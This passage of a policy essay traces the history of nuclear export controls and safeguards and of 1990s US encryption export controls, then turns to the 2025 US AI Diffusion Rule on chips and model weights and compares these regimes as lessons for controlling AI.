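Fissile material is scarce, and a state that wants more has to make or obtain it. Inspectors can therefore keep accounts of it. They record how much enters a plant, weigh and sample what comes out, and seal what is in storage. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make one bomb. If that much is missing from the accounts, inspectors have a specific discrepancy to ask about. Anyone who wants a similar bargain for AI has to find something else to count, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

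The plants were also hard to hide for the first few decades. The wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to figures from the physicist R. Scott Kemp cited in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Reactors give off heat, and reprocessing plants release telltale gases. Miller points out that a country with a civil programme also buys regularly from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies more opportunities to watch it.

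Violations left visible physical evidence, but detection still often came late, and someone then had to act on it. American intelligence noticed a North Korean reactor under construction in 1982, two years after work began, and took until 1984 to realise that it was a larger type better suited to making plutonium. By the time the United States had mobilised international action in 1992, the IAEA believed that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

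### India's test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave outside inspectors no right to check. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise.

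Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. An American government study dated five days after India's nuclear test, which Miller quotes, still recommended vigorous commercial cooperation as a way to keep influence over foreign programmes. But the test had shown that a promise without inspection was worth little, and that a country could avoid one supplier's conditions by turning to a less demanding supplier.

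Seven supplier states, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began to meet in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. Under the guidelines, members should export items on a "trigger list", such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, only if the buyer's government formally rules out any explosive use, accepts IAEA safeguards on the items and protects them against theft. The buyer also needs the supplier's consent before passing sensitive items to a third country. Members should be especially restrained in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

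The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its guidelines in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Buyers outside the five nuclear-weapon states now had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those they had built without foreign help. The United States had made this a condition of its own exports in 1978. The group also created a second list for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Members adopt the guidelines by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export laws, so no member can force another to refuse a sale.

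Many importing states called the group a cartel. They had signed a treaty that promised the fullest possible exchange, and a few sellers had then met in private to add conditions on which the buyers had no vote. The sellers were also protecting a valuable business, because a country that cannot enrich its own uranium has to keep buying fuel. That business has remained concentrated. According to Miller's article, thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the group, as did all five main reactor exporters.

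The group's defenders can answer that a commercial cartel restricts sales to raise prices, whereas the NSG's members kept competing for reactor contracts. Common conditions stop buyers from playing one seller off against another, and Miller cites research finding that competition between suppliers lowers export standards. This is a good defence of the group's purpose, but it does not answer the complaint about dependence, because members are least willing to export the technology that would let a buyer do without them.

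Some countries responded by developing nuclear technology themselves. Argentina, which faced new American conditions on fuel, secretly built an enrichment plant and announced it in 1983. Its neighbour and rival Brazil was running its own secret programme at the time. For several years the refusals left each country unsure what the other was building, which is close to what the destabilisation argument would predict. But in 1991 they resolved this uncertainty by opening their plants to each other's inspectors, and neither built a bomb.

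### The Khan network and India's exemption

Pakistan's programme exposed a gap in the suppliers' controls. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop gas centrifuges, which now do most of the world's uranium enrichment. He took designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, with parts bought from European firms. China later gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a weapon design, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009).

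From 1987 to 2002, by Kroenig's dates, Pakistan and Khan passed the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. Pakistan was not a member of the NSG and had no reason to follow its guidelines. A country that the main suppliers refuse can in time become a supplier itself, and the others then cannot control its terms of sale.

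In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule on full safeguards. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and American companies wanted the trade. India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

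Supporters pointed out that inspectors would now see more of India's nuclear industry than before. Critics replied that the group had rewarded the country whose test had led to its creation, while states that had given up the bomb still had to accept the full conditions. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. As with Britain in 1958, a country that had built the bomb despite the controls got better terms than countries that had not built one. This weakens a system based on denying technology, because a determined state can then expect the penalty for defiance to lapse eventually.

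### Does nuclear assistance spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil assistance were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supports the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

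Kroenig looked only at what he calls sensitive assistance: help designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that can produce such material. He left out power reactors and scientific exchanges. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Nine acquired nuclear weapons, and three of the nine (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. He lists twelve recipients in total. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona and gave it a weapon design. Egypt looked for a supplier for years, but the Soviet Union and China turned it down, and it never got a bomb.

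Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the risk that a country acquires the bomb at a given time if it has not done so already. The model gives each factor a coefficient β, and a factor that is present multiplies the risk by e^β. For sensitive assistance:

β = 2.093, and e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

The risk is therefore about eight times as high with assistance as without it, an increase of 711 per cent. The estimate is very imprecise because the data include so few nuclear powers. Its standard error of 0.641 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times the risk without assistance.

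Another problem is that suppliers may have helped countries that were going to build a bomb anyway. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis for the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, and the increase fell to 338 per cent. He also compared recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and found an increase of more than 1,200 per cent. That comparison corrects only for differences he measured, such as income and rivalry, and not for how badly a government wanted the bomb.

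He also found that countries with a steel industry and more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity had about 30 times the risk of similar countries without them. A supplier can therefore do little about the most capable states. Countries in a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire the bomb, although this result was statistically weak and disappeared among countries that already had programmes. It fits the British case, in which ministers decided to build the bomb before Britain had such a pact.

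Both studies count against the claim that denial makes the world more dangerous, at least if the danger is more nuclear states. If Fuhrmann is right, even ordinary civil trade carries a risk, and suppliers should refuse more often. Kroenig's results support a narrower policy of withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology and weapon designs. Kroenig was also among the scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). But neither study measures distrust or the risk of war, and a country that suppliers refuse may become a more hostile neighbour even if it never builds a bomb.

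Miller challenges the link between civil nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He counts 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries pursued them after 1954, but only five of these had started building a power reactor beforehand, and only Argentina had one in operation. In his analysis, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to get them once they tried.

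His first reason is that a civil programme attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide. His second is that sanctions do more damage to a country with a civil programme, because most reactors depend on imported fuel and parts. Both reasons favour the treaty's bargain over the ban of 1946. A supplier that already refuses all trade cannot threaten to cut it off, so the other country has less reason to comply.

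Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than it appears, because they measure different things. Miller counts power reactors, while Fuhrmann counts agreements, which also cover research reactors and training. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, CIRUS. Fuhrmann's data include this kind of help, but it does not make a country a nuclear energy state in Miller's. The conditions of sale also matter, since CIRUS came without inspections and most later power reactors came with them.

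### Kemp's argument that controls matter less

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions whether suppliers still have much to withhold. He studies the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each machine enriches the uranium slightly and passes it to the next. He argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods, citing the history of twenty countries and declassified American and British studies.

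Centrifuge plants also lack many of the features that made older plants easy to find. In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a few engineers, helped by some dozens of technicians, could build a plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. Officials had anticipated this risk. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a report from about fifty years earlier in which a contractor judged that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult".

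If Kemp is right, most countries without the bomb have chosen not to build it, and export controls deserve less credit than their defenders give them. He concludes that governments may need to return to institutions that address why states want nuclear weapons. This gives the destabilisation argument some support, because an export refusal that humiliates or frightens a state can give it more reason to want nuclear weapons while barely reducing its ability to build them.

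The recent cases fit his argument less well. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* notes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp's history suggests that they might have managed with a simpler design and more patience. But Kroenig reports that Iraq spent ten years and many billions of dollars on several ways of enriching uranium, including centrifuges, without producing a bomb. A badly organised programme can fail even with a technology that is theoretically within its reach, and export controls can add years of delay for such countries.

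## American export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 the United States controlled most encryption exports under the same law as missiles and tanks. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Nuclear export controls dealt with scarce material and large machines, but encryption is applied mathematics, and by the 1990s much of it was software that anyone could copy. The United States gave up most of the restrictions in January 2000, and people who doubt that governments can control AI models often cite this history.

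### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armed forces were almost the only customers for encryption. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that the United States therefore put all encryption on the munitions list. Both authors opposed the controls, and Diffie had helped to invent public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The State Department ran the munitions list and took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

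Exporters much preferred having their products on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to needing a licence from the State Department. Commerce had to decide on applications within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent product, and exporters could challenge its decisions in court. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign competition, and no court could review its licensing decisions. It also wanted to know who the final customer was, which companies selling software through shops could not say.

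The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, identifies two purposes of the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, though officials did not expect to stop the spread for ever. It also wanted to monitor and influence what companies developed. Licence applicants had to explain in detail how their products worked.

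The government had first tried to control research. In the 1970s, an NSA employee warned a professional society for engineers that a conference talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography could break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Diffie and Landau write that the NSA also hoped for legal powers over cryptography like those the government claimed over atomic information. An expert committee recommended only that researchers send their papers to the agency voluntarily, and after that the government concentrated on controlling products.

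### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a software company, RSA Data Security, agreed on a faster export route for mass-market programs. A program could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. If the program used public-key cryptography to agree on that key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without consulting the public.

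A key is a string of ones and zeros, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try them one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work:

time to try every key = 2ⁿ ÷ keys tried per second

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives its speed as roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed:

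| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so no improvement in computers of this kind would bring 128-bit keys within reach. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. EFF was lucky and found the key after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possibilities.

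EFF built its code-breaking machine for less than $250,000 to disprove what officials had been telling Congress. At a 1997 hearing, the FBI director asked the NSA's deputy director how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message, and the deputy director answered that a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. A much cheaper machine with chips designed for the job would have needed less than seven years.

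By then, amateurs could break 40-bit keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke one in eight days on a single graphics computer. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Diffie and Landau point out that weak encryption could still have caused the NSA trouble. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is impossible if decrypting each one takes even 12 seconds. The 40-bit limit preserved the NSA's ability to read messages it had already singled out, but not its ability to search everything it intercepted.

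The rules made an exception for banks, which could use encryption of any strength for money transactions because officials accepted that the financial system needed protection. Products that only checked a user's identity or showed whether someone had altered a file were also largely free of control. American companies could usually get licences to use stronger encryption in their own foreign offices, but this practice was informal and often slow.

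### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with 128-bit keys. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan, so a reader abroad could turn the book back into a working program. The government did not try to stop the book, and it never claimed that printed code lacked the constitutional protection of other publications.

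The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed a standard with an 80-bit cipher, usually known by the name of its chip, Clipper. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, which they could combine when they had legal authority to listen in. The government adopted the standard, but few people bought the chips. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a device whose traffic American officials could decrypt.

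Officials repeatedly offered to loosen export controls in exchange for access to keys. In 1995 they offered to relax the rules for 64-bit encryption software if an approved body held the keys. From 1997 a company could export DES fairly freely for two years if it promised to develop products with "key recovery", which was much the same arrangement under a new name.

Diffie and Landau believe that this campaign weakened support for the controls inside the government. Officials defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit the police, who investigate one suspect at a time with a court order. Key recovery offered little to the intelligence agencies, which wanted to sift large amounts of foreign traffic unnoticed, and they became less insistent on the controls.

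### The National Research Council and the move to Commerce

Sixteen experts wrote the National Research Council's 1996 study, and thirteen of them had security clearances. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that companies should be able to export DES easily, though it wanted to relax the controls gradually rather than abolish them. Many critics of the controls had expected a panel with so many former officials to support the administration. The study carried unusual weight because the government could not say, as it often did, that its critics would think differently if they had seen the secret evidence.

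The panel found that export rules were also weakening the encryption that Americans used. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with strong encryption in American shops, but its downloadable version had only the weaker encryption allowed for export, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Other companies avoided making two versions, mainly because of the cost of marketing and supporting both. About half of the industry's sales were abroad, so these companies usually sold only the exportable version.

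The panel could not establish how much business American companies were losing. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Some companies would criticise the rules only in confidence, because they feared that speaking publicly would hurt their next licence application.

Late in 1996 the government moved export licensing for most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* lists the new entries on Commerce's control list: 5A002 for equipment, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved too, which made exporters doubt that much would change. In July 1998 EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products that September, when customers already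 expected 128 bits.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it online, but the export rules required him to get a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow prior restraints because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech.

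The government argued that source code is mainly a device, because a computer can turn it into a working program. A federal judge disagreed in April 1996 and treated source code as speech. In May 1999, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review.

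The appeal ruling never became a lasting precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government announced it would loosen the rules. It then argued that there was nothing left to decide, and the court agreed. Diffie and Landau believe the government was relieved, because the Supreme Court might otherwise have struck down the controls on source code altogether.

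Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on the website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court in 1998, but in April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. This ruling stands, but the court also accepted that national security can justify restricting such speech, and it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether these controls went too far.

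Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* settles how the law would apply to AI models. Both rulings relied on the fact that people read source code, but nobody can read a file of model weights in the same way. A developer could still argue that publishing weights communicates something to researchers, but the rulings would support that argument less than the phrase "code is speech" suggests.

### Foreign competitors and the rules of January 2000

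*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. An industry-backed group campaigning against the controls partly funded the survey, but an appendix lists the products, so others could check the count.

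A count of products is weak evidence of how many people use them or how good they are. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones. In 1996 the National Research Council had looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious mistakes, including one product that accepted a one-character key. It saw no reason to think comparable American security products were better.

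The German company Brokat is better evidence of the commercial harm. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US government advisory committee report, which found that Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the rules also cost American companies sales of other software.

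The committee also reported that foreign governments and companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was untrue, but the administration's push for key recovery made it easy to believe. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted satellite and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. Diffie and Landau write that European governments, which had disagreed about encryption, now agreed that they needed it to protect against American eavesdropping.

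This gives some support to the claim that denying technology to allies breeds distrust. But Europeans were at least as angry about the spying as about the export rules, and the dispute led to looser European controls and more competition without breaking the alliance.

In 1999, five committees of the House of Representatives approved a bill to end most of the controls. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced in September that the administration would make similar changes itself, which avoided a law that would have limited its discretion. The rules of 14 January 2000 largely removed limits on key length. Companies could export "retail" products of any strength after a single review, and programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government. When the European Union removed controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners that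 June, the United States followed within weeks.

Diffie and Landau also credit the internet, which created demand for encryption, and open-source software, which has no single manufacturer to regulate. The armed forces also wanted change. They hoped to save money by buying commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from making it secure enough for military use.

### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

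An export ban works better if other suppliers join it. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM had no treaty, but its members agreed on common lists, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item to the bloc.

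According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, COCOM released mass-market encryption software from control in 1991, but the United States kept its own stricter rules. As a result, American companies faced limits that many of their competitors did not.

COCOM closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and other former opponents. It now has 42 members, but China is not one of them. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but no member can block another's exports, and the lists have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the members to free mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. It hoped that they would all control anything stronger, but the European change of policy soon ended that hope.

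Encryption is still controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EAR, the American rules on dual-use exports. Most American exporters now rely on Licence Exception ENC, which lets them export encryption without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* of the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), the government kept the power in 2000 to review products before sale, receive reports on exports, and require licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Later changes have reduced the paperwork, especially for open-source code. The government no longer tries to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreigners, but it still has a say over sales to the customers its intelligence agencies care about most.

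### FREAK and Logjam

Software written to satisfy the old export rules remained in use long after the rules had ended. Web servers in the 1990s had to communicate with both American and export versions of browsers, so programmers included "export-grade" options with weak keys. Many servers still offered these options in 2015, when researchers published two ways to exploit them.

The FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, requires an attacker who can alter traffic between a browser and a website, for instance on a public wireless network. The attacker changes the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, the maximum under the 1992 conditions. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this key although they had not requested it. The key contains a number of about 155 digits, and anyone who can find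 its two prime factors can read the traffic. Finding them took a major research effort in the 1990s, but by 2015 it took several hours of rented computing and cost about $100. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could expose many connections. The NSA's public website was among the sites at risk.

The Logjam attack followed in May and exploited export-grade options in Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. Here the weakness was in the rules for setting up secure connections, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Many servers also used the same few prime numbers. After about a week of preparation for one of these primes, the researchers needed a minute or two to break a connection that used it.

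Browser makers and website owners then removed the old options, and there is no public evidence that criminals or spies had used either attack. But for 15 years after the government changed the rules, the weakness it had required for foreigners left Americans exposed as well. The officials who chose the limits in 1992 could not remove them from software already in use.

### Did the controls fail?

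Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work poorly against software that anyone can copy and share at almost no cost. PGP fits this account well, as do the legal ways around the rules, such as selling a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company that then added its own.

The controls were more successful at delaying the spread of encryption, which was the government's aim. The National Research Council found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into everyday programs such as word processors. Specialists could download a strong cipher, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept that the policy succeeded for forty of its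 fifty years.

Ten more years of readable messages are valuable to an intelligence agency even if every message is encrypted afterwards, but outsiders can't tell how valuable because the results are secret. The National Research Council noted that few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, so some of the delay probably had nothing to do with export law. It also noted that the major powers designed their own ciphers, which American rules could not affect. The controls worked better against ordinary companies and individuals than against the governments whose messages the NSA most wanted to read.

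The history of encryption therefore shows that a government can influence what large companies sell, but has little power over an idea that others can put into practice with few resources. Frontier AI is different because training costs so much. A competent programmer can write a working cipher from a published paper in a few days, on an ordinary computer. Building a frontier model from a paper would also require thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a large team's practical know-how. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that single training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

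However, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer would need only an eighth as much to match a particular model. Controls on frontier models can therefore also delay other developers, but the delay may be shorter than the one the NSA gained with encryption.

A frontier model may never leave its owner's servers, whereas customers can use a cipher only if they have it on their own machines. Open-weight models are the closer parallel to PGP. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, while the American order of June 2026 restricted access to a running service. In the 1990s, officials could not switch off a browser that a bank in Frankfurt had already installed. If the same bank now relies on an American model over the internet,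 officials can cut off its access, which makes the control much more effective and gives the bank more reason to look for another supplier.

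## The American rule on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The first American export control written specifically for AI models grew out of the controls on chips. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. It wanted to keep the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services from using AI to plan operations, design weapons and monitor citizens. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip controls to more countries and to companies headquartered in China or other states under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

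Earlier chip controls targeted rivals and countries that might pass chips on to them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. It came out in the last week of the Biden administration, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

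BIS worried that chips and weights would reach China through third countries. Chinese companies had already bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and thieves could copy weights even in an allied country with good export laws. But BIS expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and American developers to need data centres abroad. It therefore made exceptions, which depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters.

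### Three groups of countries

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen allies and partners | Usually no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions | No licence if the recipient meets security conditions |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national limit, then denial | Presumption of denial |
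| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed states | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The first group consisted of Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle group with India, Israel and Switzerland.

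BIS set the limits on chips in units of total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the limit for a country whose government promised to protect the chips to American standards. Buyers of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

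At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 50,000 H100s together could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. As BIS intended, the limit would therefore have let a country train large models but not keep up with the frontier.

A company in the middle group could get many more chips by becoming a "validated end user", which meant passing a government review and meeting detailed security requirements. Its own limit in each country would start at 633 million TPP and rise to about 5.1 billion, equivalent to 320,000 H100s, in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about a year behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models. Cloud companies from the first group could obtain a broader authorisation, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the group. American companies with this authorisation also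 had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that also appears in China's draft rules of October 2026. The count included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but not collecting and preparing data. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. BIS left out smaller models because data centres around the world already stored their weights and foreign developers offered similar models.

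Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. BIS gave several reasons:

- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones.
- Small companies and research groups used open models for work that the large developers did not do, such as specialised translation and research on AI safety.
- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for risks.

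BIS concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", but kept the option of revising that conclusion. It also exempted users who gave an open model a limited amount of extra training, generally up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A second exemption applied to closed models less capable than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. The scope of 4E091 therefore depended on what other developers published. Given the four-month lag that Epoch AI later measured, a new closed model might not have stayed subject to the rule for long.

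*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This is true of any attempt to permanently deny foreigners a given level of AI capability. But the rule also set security conditions for storing the newest closed weights abroad. Thieves have the most reason to steal those weights, so even a few months of better protection could have been worthwhile.

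The entry also covered models made outside the United States. Under a "foreign direct product rule", American export law can apply to a foreign product if its makers used certain American technology. BIS believed that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. It therefore claimed authority over the weights of any closed model above the threshold trained on such chips.

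If a company in Bangalore had trained such a model on Nvidia chips and kept the weights private, it would have needed American permission to send them to a customer in Mumbai, and BIS would normally have refused. A company in Paris could have sent similar weights to a German customer without a licence if the customer met the security conditions. The Indian company could have avoided the control by publishing its weights, but that would have made them available to everyone, including the people BIS most wanted to keep them from.

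BIS justified its strict review policy by citing the risk that a terrorist group might obtain a model's weights and keep the model's abilities permanently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that only one licence exception covered weights. Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen countries could use it to receive weights, either at home or at their data centres in the middle group.

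The rule also placed no new restrictions on using models through websites or APIs, because BIS wanted people around the world to benefit from the models while the weights were stored securely. It did not apply the deemed-export requirement for weights to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the first group. A Chinese engineer at a Californian developer would therefore not have needed a licence under this rule to work with controlled weights. The order of June 2026 took the opposite approach on both points.

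### Objections from abroad and from industry

Most of the anger was about chips and being in the second group. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on some EU member states, and that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued that the rule would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. The Trump administration later adopted much of this criticism. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

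Some people who worried about losing allies still liked the rule. In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, described it as an imperfect attempt at balance and feared that President Trump would replace it with something harsher. He warned that allies who found American policy "protectionist or unpredictable" might start building AI beyond American influence, but he gave no example of a country that had done so because of the rule.

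BIS answered that the limits would encourage foreign companies to adopt American security standards. By 2027, one validated company could have had more than six times as many chips as the standard limit for its whole country. A government could also get its country's limit doubled by offering assurances. The same approach had worked in the nuclear trade, where many countries accepted inspections in return for reactors and fuel.

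This answer is good on chips but weaker on weights. A government in the middle group could not qualify its companies for the licence exception by giving assurances, and their licence applications would still have faced a presumption of denial. The offer also depended on the United States keeping its commitments for years. BIS had set no limits beyond 2027, and a foreign company would have had to spend money on security before it knew what the next administration would do. The new administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

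### From non-enforcement to rescission

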